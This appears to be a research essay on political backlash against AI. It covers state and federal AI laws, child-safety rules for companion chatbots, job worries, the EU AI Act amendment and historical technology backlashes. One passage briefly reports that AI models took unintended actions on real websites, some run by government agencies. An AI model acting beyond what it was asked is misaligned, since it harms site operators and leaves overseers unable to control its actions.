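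Americans were already worried about AI in 2025, yet both governors accepted weaker laws than legislators had proposed. Illinois later went further with SB 315, the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If public anger strengthened any of the three laws, it was most likely this one, although legislators had another reason to act by then.

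That reason was an advance in AI. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it could hack into software. Illinois legislators passed their bill the following month, and the White House issued an executive order on AI security at about the same time. The model could have alarmed legislators even if no voters had complained to them.

#### The White House accord

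On 29 September 2026, after nearly a year of trying to remove state rules, the Trump administration signed voluntary commitments with AI companies. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the agreement refers to "Super Intelligence" because the administration now uses that term for all AI. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due a month later.

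The accord came five weeks before the election, so fear of voters could explain the change. But also in September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) describes a surge in public attention to AI risk after he resigned. The effects of anger and insiders' warnings are hard to separate here, since each can reinforce the other.

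Two later events may affect the standards that follow the accord, though they cannot explain the accord itself. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned. On 9 October Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by government agencies.

The commitments include much of what Illinois's law requires, but they are voluntary, so no court can enforce them. A company could also hire a lenient auditor without breaking them.

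### Rules for children and companion chatbots

Legislators have moved faster to protect children from companion chatbots, which hold conversations in the role of a friend or partner. California's SB 243, which Newsom signed in October 2025, requires operators to have a plan for users who talk about suicide and to keep sexual content away from minors. The chatbot must also remind minors every three hours that they are not talking to a person and that they should take a break. The state Senate passed the bill 33 to 3. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred minors from using many companion chatbots.

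Particular tragedies prompted much of this. Parents whose teenagers had died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots sued the companies and testified in Congress. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* links reports of such deaths to an FTC inquiry into companion chatbots and a Senate Republican investigation of AI companies.

Even people who want to override state AI laws usually make an exception for children. In his executive order, Trump told officials not to propose overriding state child-safety laws, and the FRONTIER Act would leave protections for minors in place. This resembles the politics of social media, where protecting children was the one kind of regulation both parties could agree on.

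None of this shows that children's safety has displaced laws on severe harm. California legislators passed SB 53 and SB 243 in the same month, and Newsom signed them two weeks apart. New York's legislature also dealt with both subjects in 2025. A legislature can pass two AI bills in a session despite limited time, particularly when the same members support both.

Congress may be different, because it passes far fewer laws and a popular bill on chatbots could let members say they had dealt with AI. At a panel discussion after the election, Nick Penniman, founder of the political reform group Issue One, was worried about this kind of delay. Mills reports that he understood the case for starting with children but feared that "time is gonna move very quickly here". He wants a federal agency that can evaluate AI systems before companies release them.

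### Jobs, and the debate in 33 parliaments

More Americans worry about AI's effect on jobs than about most other AI risks, but this worry has led to very little law. Since March 2025 New York has asked companies that announce mass layoffs to tick a box if automation was a reason. In October 2025 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire workers. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium on AI data centres. Sanders had earlier warned in a report that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs.

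Laws are lacking partly because politicians do not know what to propose. According to Mills, the Democratic campaign adviser Andrew Mamo admitted that there was no robust set of policy answers yet. The possibilities included training and rules on AI-related layoffs, though officials enforcing such rules would struggle to tell which layoffs AI had caused.

National parliaments have also spent very little time on AI's effect on work, according to Chueri and Törnberg. They searched speeches from 33 parliaments for terms related to AI and automation, then used a language model to pick out 5,317 that concerned work and classify what each speaker proposed. A person also coded 538 speeches, and the model's classification of whether a speech concerned AI and work matched the person's 97.8 per cent of the time.

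Between 2023 and early 2026, speeches on AI and related technologies rose from 1.06 to 1.70 per cent of the total. The share of these that concerned work rose from 18.0 to 33.8 per cent. Together, the two figures for 2026 give the share of all speeches:

1.70% × 33.8% ≈ 0.57%

Attention to AI and work tripled from 0.19 per cent in about three years but remained very small. Most of the proposals favoured adoption. Among those for regulation or restriction, 36 per cent concerned copyright and the protection of creative work, 27 per cent concerned safeguards against job displacement, and 13 per cent concerned limits on software that manages workers.

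Writers, musicians and publishers are probably prominent because they already had organisations and laws to defend. Governing parties were more favourable to AI than opposition parties, even after Chueri and Törnberg accounted for ideology, so a party that attacks AI in opposition may become friendlier to it once it is responsible for the economy. The study covers speeches about work but does not examine laws, and it cannot show whether concern for jobs is taking time away from severe risks.

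### The European Union's amendment

The European Union is a harder test of redirection, because a 2026 amendment to its AI Act added one rule and postponed others. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced a ban on apps that turn ordinary photographs into fake nude images. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The amendment, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains. Many of these duties would otherwise have applied from August 2026.

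The dates suggest that the ban and the delay had separate causes, although together they look like redirection, with legislators banning something that disgusts voters while delaying broader protections. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, mainly to reduce the burden on companies and because the technical standards were not ready. Weeks later, users of Musk's chatbot Grok made sexualised images of women and children, and the scandal created demand for the ban. Legislators then added the ban to a bill that would have postponed the duties anyway.

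The term "high-risk" is also misleading. It covers uses such as recruitment, exams and credit scoring, where the danger is mostly unfair or careless treatment of individuals. Separate rules in the AI Act cover severe harm from the most capable models. These rules began to apply in August 2025, and the amendment did not postpone them. The EU case is therefore fairly good evidence that a vivid abuse can lead to a quick ban while other protections are delayed, but it is not evidence that public anger weakened the rules on severe harm.

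### How climate change became a party issue

Climate change is the precedent that most worries people who want both parties to support AI safety. In 1988 George H. W. Bush, a Republican, campaigned for president on a promise to act against the greenhouse effect. In Gallup's 1997 polls, about half of each party thought global warming had begun. By 2008 about three quarters of Democrats but four in ten Republicans thought so.

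In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. Like the 99 to 1 vote on preemption, this vote showed agreement on what to reject. The parties divided once they had to decide what climate policy to adopt.

Merkley and Stecula (2021) argue that many Republican voters came to doubt climate science by reacting against Democrats rather than by following their own leaders. The more common explanation is that Republican leaders and industry-funded sceptics taught their supporters to doubt it. In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula compared years of news coverage with changes in public opinion. They found that Democratic politicians appeared in climate coverage more often than Republican sceptics did, and that Democratic messages increased before Republican scepticism did. Comparing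 dates cannot rule out other causes, but their argument implies that a party can polarise an issue simply by adopting it enthusiastically.

Some Democrats are now adopting AI as a campaign issue. *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) describes the party turning anxiety about AI into a theme for the next presidential race. The Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) found that 125 Democratic campaigns but only 28 Republican ones ran advertisements in 2026 about holding technology companies to account. The group, which wants Democrats to go further, used search terms that included "big tech", "data center" and "kids online" but nothing specific to testing or severe risk. Its figures show that Democrats criticize the technology industry in more campaigns than Republicans do, but not that AI safety has yet become a Democratic issue.

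The two are starting to mix. In a victory speech, Georgia's Democratic senator Jon Ossoff, a possible presidential candidate, attacked technology leaders who build themselves bunkers while warning that AI could cause human extinction. The conservative group Alliance for a Better Future ran an advertisement in Kansas that promoted AI and warned that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would try to regulate it for their own benefit. Both are elite cues of the kind Merkley and Stecula studied, and the Kansas advertisement signals to Republicans whom they should disagree with.

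But Republicans also hear cues in favour of regulation. Trump himself signed the White House accord, and Tech Brew describes a growing dispute between the party's populists and its Silicon Valley allies. The AI companies are split too, whereas most oil and coal companies were on the same side of the climate debate and increasingly close to one party. AI safety is still less partisan in Congress than climate policy was by 2008. The FRONTIER Act has three Republican sponsors, and neither full chamber has voted on a major safety bill. The growing gap between the parties in trust of AI companies could make the issue more partisan.

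### Whether safety advocates should welcome the anger

Supporters of AI safety rules disagree about how useful the public's anger is to them. Brad Carson, a co-founder of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said after the election that voters wanted "rules for AI and data centers". In this optimistic view, experts can write a good bill, but only voters can make legislators afraid to ignore it and overcome an industry with $100 million to spend. Leading the Future's retreat from close races gives this view some support.

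Anger is less useful for deciding what a rule should contain. A moratorium may delay the building of new data centres, but it does not require anyone to test the models running in existing ones. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, argued on the same panel as Penniman that ordinary liability law could deal with some specific harms but would be inadequate for existential risk. He mentioned testing before release and incident reporting as further safeguards. Few people demonstrate in support of incident-reporting deadlines, so legislators who want these safeguards have to attach them to something voters care about more.

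Combining safety rules with a cause that people are angrier about can also lose votes. A Republican from a district that wants data centres might support audits on their own but not in a bill that also restricts construction. Mamo warned against treating local opposition as a mandate for a national ban, because some places want the investment. Public First tries to avoid a partisan fight by running a separate arm for each party, but most of the Republicans it backed in close races lost, so the next Congress will have fewer Republicans whom it helped elect.

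## What the cases share, where they differ and what they predict for AI

Organised opposition to a technology has started anywhere from several years before the technology became common to about two decades after. Dates in the table are for the United States unless it lists another place, and both lags are in years.

| Case | First use | Wide adoption | Organised opposition | First binding restriction | Opposition lag | Policy lag | Who reacted, and whom they blamed | Trigger | What changed |
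|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshing machines (Britain) | 1786 | 1810 to 1830 | 1830 | None | 0 to 20 | None | Farm labourers; farmers, machines, some Irish workers | Bad harvest, revolutions abroad | Votes for parliamentary reform |
| Industrial robots (western Europe) | 1961 (US) | After the mid-1990s | None | None | None | None | Exposed voters; immigrants and trade | None | More votes for the radical right |
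| Contraceptive pill | 1960 | About 1965 | None for a ban | None | None | None | Few opponents | None | Disputes over who pays |
| Legal abortion | 1967 | 1973 | 1967 (Catholics), 1979 (evangelicals) | 1976 | −6 and 6 | 3, from Roe | Catholics, housewives, evangelicals; courts and feminists | Roe v. Wade, a dispute over church schools | Parties divided, Roe overturned |
| IVF | 1980 | 2000 to 2005 | 2024 (Southern Baptists) | 1986 (Louisiana) | 19 to 24 | None | Southern Baptists; clinics | Alabama court ruling | Alabama protected clinics |
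| Nuclear power | 1957 | After 1974 | 1974 | 1976 | Zero or negative | 2 | Residents, environmentalists; utilities and regulators | Licensing, later accidents | Delays, higher costs, state bans |
| Social media | 2006 | 2012 | 2018 | 2023 | 6 | 5 | Parents, former technology workers; platforms | Data scandal, teenagers' mental health | Phone rules in schools |
| Social media (Australia) | 2006 | 2012 | 2024 | 2025 | 12 | 1 | Parents, newspapers, politicians; platforms | A book, an approaching election | Minimum age of 16 |
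| AI, through its data centres | 2022 | 2024 to 2026 | 2025 | 2026 | −1 to 1 | 1 | Residents; developers and AI companies | Building proposals, electricity bills | Local bans, statewide pauses |

Legislators sometimes act before a movement does. Louisiana restricted IVF 38 years before the Southern Baptists objected to it, so the IVF row has no policy lag. Colorado passed a law on discrimination by AI systems in 2024, before groups opposed to data centres had spread across the country.

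The opposition lag also depends on when a technology counts as common.

| Case | Early date for wide adoption | Late date | Opposition lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshing machines | 1810, in every county survey | 1830, in perhaps four parishes in ten | 0 to 20 |
| Abortion, evangelical opponents | 1970, legal in five states | 1973, legal nationally | 6 to 9 |
| Nuclear power | 1973, orders peak | 1985, 90 reactors running | −11 to 1 |
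| Social media | 2011, half of adults use it | 2015, three quarters of teenagers have smartphones | 3 to 7 |
| Social media (Australia) | 2011 | 2015 | 9 to 13 |
| AI | 2024, a third of adults use chatbots | 2026, half do | −1 to 1 |

Opponents of nuclear power and AI organised early, whichever of the two dates is used, and Southern Baptists were very late to oppose IVF. The other cases overlap so much that their order is uncertain. An average lag would be meaningless, and so would a forecast that added that average to ChatGPT's release date.

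### Which explanation of the delay fits

None of the four explanations fits every case. Ogburn's explanation, accumulating harm, fits threshing machines best, because unrest built up before 1830. It fits nuclear power and AI poorly, because their opponents organised before most of the harm they feared could have happened. Collingridge's explanation, effects discovered late, fits social media better than nuclear power, whose opponents knew from the start what worried them.

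The evidence is weakest for Norris and Inglehart's theory that a majority turns against change as it becomes a minority. Activists on both sides of the abortion debate in California were about the same age, and recent concern about AI has grown most among young adults.

The explanation that leaders revive a dormant grievance fits more of the cases than any other. Strategists brought evangelicals into the campaign against abortion, and a state premier and a newspaper group turned Australian parents' worries into a law. But this fit is weak evidence, because almost any movement that changes something has leaders by the time it succeeds. The Swing rioters had no national leaders, and residents of several American towns were fighting data centres before candidates for governor took up the subject. Leaders therefore explain when a grievance becomes a law or a party position better than they explain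 when it begins.

### Why some opponents won restrictions

Opponents won binding limits on abortion, nuclear power, social media and data centres. Threshing machines and robots changed politics, but governments did not restrict the machines.

A visible target helps a backlash succeed. A reactor or a data centre has an address and needs a permit, and a social media platform has an owner whom a government can fine. Robots and the pill are harder to target, because robots stand inside factories that workers depend on for their jobs, and women take the pill in private. But a visible target is not enough. Threshing machines were easy to find and break, but the rioters could not vote, and the landowners in Parliament had no reason to ban the machines on their behalf.

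Triggering events seem to matter less. Orders for American reactors collapsed four years before Three Mile Island, and no single disaster preceded Australia's age limit or the votes on data centres. An event can determine the month in which a government acts, but usually only if opponents are already organised.

People who lose out protest less if they have alternatives, such as the jobs open to threshers near manufacturing towns. Users' alternatives matter too. IVF patients had no substitute, so Alabama's legislators rushed to protect the clinics. But a town that refuses a data centre can keep using chatbots that run elsewhere, so its residents give up little beyond tax revenue and jobs.

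Opponents may also change a technology without stopping it, and safer nuclear reactors are a partial example. *Resistance to new technology* (Bauer, 1995) compares nuclear power, information technology and biotechnology, and argues that resistance is a constructive force that shapes technology.

These comparisons are only suggestive, because the table's nine rows are too few for a statistical analysis to separate the effects of at least five possible causes.

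### Technologies that caused little lasting opposition

A larger problem is that all these cases were chosen because people reacted. They can show how a backlash develops, but not how likely one is, because that also depends on how many technologies changed people's lives as much without provoking a lasting political reaction. Suppose six technologies did provoke one. If they were six of only eight that changed people's lives this much, a reaction is the normal result. If they were six of sixty, it happens one time in ten.

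Household appliances are a good test because they changed home life so much. *Engines of Liberation* (Greenwood, Seshadri and Yorukoglu, 2005) reports that the average American household spent 58 hours a week on housework in 1900 and 18 in 1975. In a study from the 1940s, one farmer's wife needed about four hours to wash a load of laundry by hand and 41 minutes with electric machines.

Greenwood and colleagues built a model in which families decide whether to buy appliances and whether the wife should take a paid job. Women's labour force participation rose by 51 percentage points in the model, and better and cheaper appliances alone produced 28 of those points. Bailey attributed three points of a 20-point rise in participation among young women to early access to the pill.

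The two estimates cover different women and decades, and the appliance estimate comes from a simulation, not a comparison of real places. Invention & Technology's *Less Work For Mother?* questions whether appliances saved labour at all. But no religious movement or political party organised against washing machines and vacuum cleaners, even though, if the simulation is roughly right, they did more than the pill to take women out of the home.

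Cash machines are a similar case at work. Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*, explains that the average urban bank branch in the United States needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened 43 per cent more of them in urban areas:

13 ÷ 20 × 1.43 ≈ 0.93

These figures imply about 7 per cent fewer urban tellers after 16 years, but Bessen found no fall in teller jobs overall. Tellers spent less time counting cash and more time selling financial services.

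Teller jobs did eventually decline. The University of Michigan's Ford School mentions a 15 per cent fall between 2022 and 2023, and attributes branch closures largely to digital banking. One year's figure could be unreliable, but a technology can leave an occupation intact for decades before later versions shrink it. Even then, tellers do not seem to have formed a lasting movement against the technology.

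#### What the quiet cases have in common

Calestous Juma studied 600 years of disputes over innovation. In *Why do people resist new technologies?* (World Economic Forum, 2016), he argues that people resist most when a few will gain while many bear the risks, or when the risks come soon and the benefits later. They also resist technologies that replace people instead of helping them. A family that bought a washing machine got the benefit itself, within a day. But many Americans expect others to profit from AI, and a town with a new data centre has the noise and the bills before it benefits from any scientific discoveries.

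Juma's own cases have the same selection problem, because he chose controversies. *Innovation and Its Enemies*, from Harvard's Weatherhead Center, lists them as coffee, the printing press, margarine, farm mechanisation, electricity, mechanical refrigeration, recorded music, and genetically modified crops and animals. The cases are still useful, because most people now accept nearly all of these innovations. The list includes electricity and refrigeration, so appliances depended on technologies that people had once opposed.

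Carl Benedikt Frey's *The Technology Trap* (2019) divides technologies into those that replace workers and those that enable them to do more. According to the review in City Journal, Frey sees recent automation as closer to the early Industrial Revolution, when machines replaced workers, than to the twentieth century, when machines mostly helped workers do more. The distinction is plausible but hard to apply in advance. For example, cash machines looked likely to replace bank tellers but for decades did not.

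National totals can also hide who loses. Bessen notes that power looms removed 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet factory weaving jobs increased because cheaper cloth sold so well. But Mokyr (1997) notes in *The Political Economy of Technological Change* that older artisans mostly stayed out of the factories, which relied on children and teenagers.

Mokyr's main argument is about who decides. Shoppers can vote for a product by buying it, but they cannot vote against it, because refusing to buy does not stop anyone else. Opponents therefore try to move the decision out of the market. Mokyr expresses this as a formula, here in simpler notation:

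decision = a × market + b × officials + (1 − a − b) × voters

The weights a and b are the shares of decisions that the market and officials make, and voters decide the rest. For washing machines and cash machines, a was close to 1, so opponents had almost nowhere to object. For reactors, it was much lower. For AI, a varies with the decision. A company can release a chatbot largely as it likes, but it needs permits for a data centre and, in some towns, the voters' approval. This would explain why general unease about AI has produced so many disputes about data centres.

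People also have reason to fight over who gets to decide. Port Washington's referendum moved some decisions from officials to voters. A federal ban on state AI laws would have moved others from state legislatures back to the market.

### What forecasters have predicted

In 2023, some people who worried about human extinction argued that moral stigma could slow AI without any new law. They expected public outrage over job losses among professionals, and over sexual and violent uses of AI, to make working on AI shameful. Researchers would move to other kinds of software, investors would sell their shares, and suppliers would refuse to sell to AI companies. Governments would then find it easier to agree on international limits.

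Little of this has happened. The closest sign is that money from AI companies embarrassed some candidates in 2026. Several safety researchers have resigned because they feared the technology, not because of stigma. The stigma would also have to take hold in China, where Lundgren and Tallberg found no clear preference for safety over innovation. Nuclear power is only a partial precedent, since its industry lost expertise after orders had stopped for mainly economic reasons.

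#### AI as the main issue of 2028

McGuire, in *The Coming AI Backlash*, predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election. McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, cites two studies in which the capabilities of leading models doubled about every four months. That pace would make the best models of November 2028 about 250 times as capable as those of early 2026, 32 months before:

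2^(32 ÷ 4) = 2^8 = 256

McGuire expects the resulting job losses, misuse and surveillance to affect voters personally. If politicians wait until then, they may respond to a crisis with a hasty law that protects nobody and still damages the industry.

The doubling rate is of little use for predicting votes. A model that is 250 times as capable does not cause 250 times as many layoffs, because companies take time to reorganise their work. Hardly any voters said AI drove their vote in 2026, so that number would also have to grow a great deal for AI to become a major voting issue. A voter who loses a job to AI in 2028 may well tell a pollster that the main issue is the economy, so McGuire could be right about the cause and still look wrong in the polls.

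Others agree about the date. Lissner (2026), in *A Populist Backlash Over AI is Brewing in America*, treats data centres as an early sign of the backlash, expects layoffs to cause more anger next and thinks AI could be a defining issue in 2028. Gardels, in *The Next US Presidential Election Will Be About AI*, expects a contest over how to cope with the upheaval. Their agreement is not strong evidence, because McGuire, Lissner and Gardels all extrapolate from the same advances, and Lissner and McGuire work at the same think tank. Lissner was right that data centres would matter in November 2026, though disputes over them were already spreading when she wrote.

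Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) makes the more modest prediction that problems with AI will accumulate until the public demands rules, as happened with cars, television and the internet. This is another list of technologies that governments eventually regulated, so it cannot show how often public concern does not lead to regulation.

#### Anger at the wrong target

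*The Coming AI Backlash* (Foreign Affairs, 2025), which has the same title as McGuire's article, argues that AI will strengthen populism. Vandenbroeck posted what appears to be a copy of the essay, with its reasoning, under the same title. The essay draws on an experiment about AI and offshoring that appears to be the one by Magistro and colleagues. In November 2023, participants in that experiment also rated possible responses from 1 to 5.

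| Response | Average support | Among Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining workers | About 4 | About 3.5 |
| Limiting immigration | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Limiting trade | 3.2 | 3.5 |

Retraining was the most popular response overall, and regulating AI came second. But the essay predicts that governments will choose the less useful responses. Before a technology spreads, the people who will gain from it have a reason to promise to compensate those who will lose. Afterwards they no longer need the losers' consent. Mokyr adds that compensation is difficult anyway, because officials have to identify the losers and measure what they lost. Deporting migrants, by contrast, seldom needs a new law, and it produces numbers that a politician can announce.

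The argument about broken promises is convincing, and the research on robots supports the argument about misplaced blame. The essay is less reliable on what people want done about AI. It claims that almost nobody wants to slow AI down, yet by 2026 about two thirds of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, and voters were blocking data centres. So far, most organised anger has been directed at AI companies and developers, not immigrants. That could change once many people have lost their jobs, which is the situation the essay describes.

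### An early reaction to a fast technology

Governments restricted AI sooner than they restricted the earlier technologies. The first restriction came 19 years after first use for American nuclear power and 17 years after for American social media, but New York paused large data centres only four years after ChatGPT's release. These intervals start at first use, so they do not depend on when each technology became common.

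The newsletter *Artificial Debates* adds that experts and the public disagree more about AI than they did about two earlier technologies at a similar stage. It cites a survey in which 76 per cent of AI experts and 24 per cent of the public expected AI to benefit them personally.

The speed of AI might make even a short policy lag too long. If capabilities keep doubling every four months, they will grow eightfold during a lag of one year, like Australia's, and 64-fold during a lag of two years, like California's for reactors. Over the five years it took to restrict phones in American schools, capabilities would grow about 33,000-fold, though it is unwise to extend such a trend that far.

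This matters more for some laws than for others. A rule that lists dangerous abilities could be out of date before it takes effect, but a duty to test each new model and report accidents stays useful much longer because it applies to whatever the company builds next. Opponents of data centres also have time to act, since a large site takes years to plan and build however quickly the software improves.

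Speed could also make a backlash stronger. Factory jobs disappeared gradually and in scattered places, so their loss was easy to blame on something else. If several professions shrank within two or three years, their members would know why and could organise together. But some people who want a backlash fear that AI will be able to do most work before workers organise, and that a strike would then no longer cost employers much.

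### Why a second reaction could follow

People could still come to oppose AI for reasons other than data centres. Southern evangelicals joined the campaign against abortion long after Catholics, for partly different reasons. Americans at first distrusted social media largely because of concerns about data and elections, and only later campaigned to protect children from it. In both cases, each new group reacted to the change that affected it.

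Most people who voted against a data centre in 2026 had not lost a job to AI. If many people do lose jobs to AI, the reaction could come from a different group. *America's coming revolt is in the 'wired belt'*, a Financial Times article by a dean at Tufts University, predicts that suburban professionals will lead it. It points out that factory workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition lacked professional networks and media skills. Lawyers and programmers have both, though the British graduates Inglese followed had barely changed their politics by 2024.

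Mokyr gives a reason to expect skilled workers to resist more than investors. Owners of water mills did little to resist steam engines because they could buy them too. A worker cannot sell an obsolete skill and buy a new one, and learning becomes harder with age. During the Industrial Revolution, artisans' children could adapt to factories even if their parents could not. If AI transforms the same occupation several times within one career, many more workers will be in the parents' position.

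A later reaction might concern relationships or status rather than income. Companion chatbots could change friendship and family life over many years, as the pill and legal abortion did, and people respected for their expertise could feel their status threatened even while their pay held up. Neither effect would show up in a survey taken four years after ChatGPT's release.

The historical cases don't show when such a reaction would begin. If opposition to AI over work lagged wide adoption by zero to 20 years, as opposition to threshing machines did, it could begin at any time between 2024 and 2046. The cases also don't settle whether the first reaction makes a second more likely. West German protesters of the 1970s helped found a party that later voted to close the reactors, and the groups now fighting data centres could likewise start to oppose chatbots or AI's effects on jobs. But by the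 time the Southern Baptists objected to IVF, so many families valued it that politicians were unwilling to put access to it at risk. Half of American adults already use chatbots, and a later movement would need the support of some of them.
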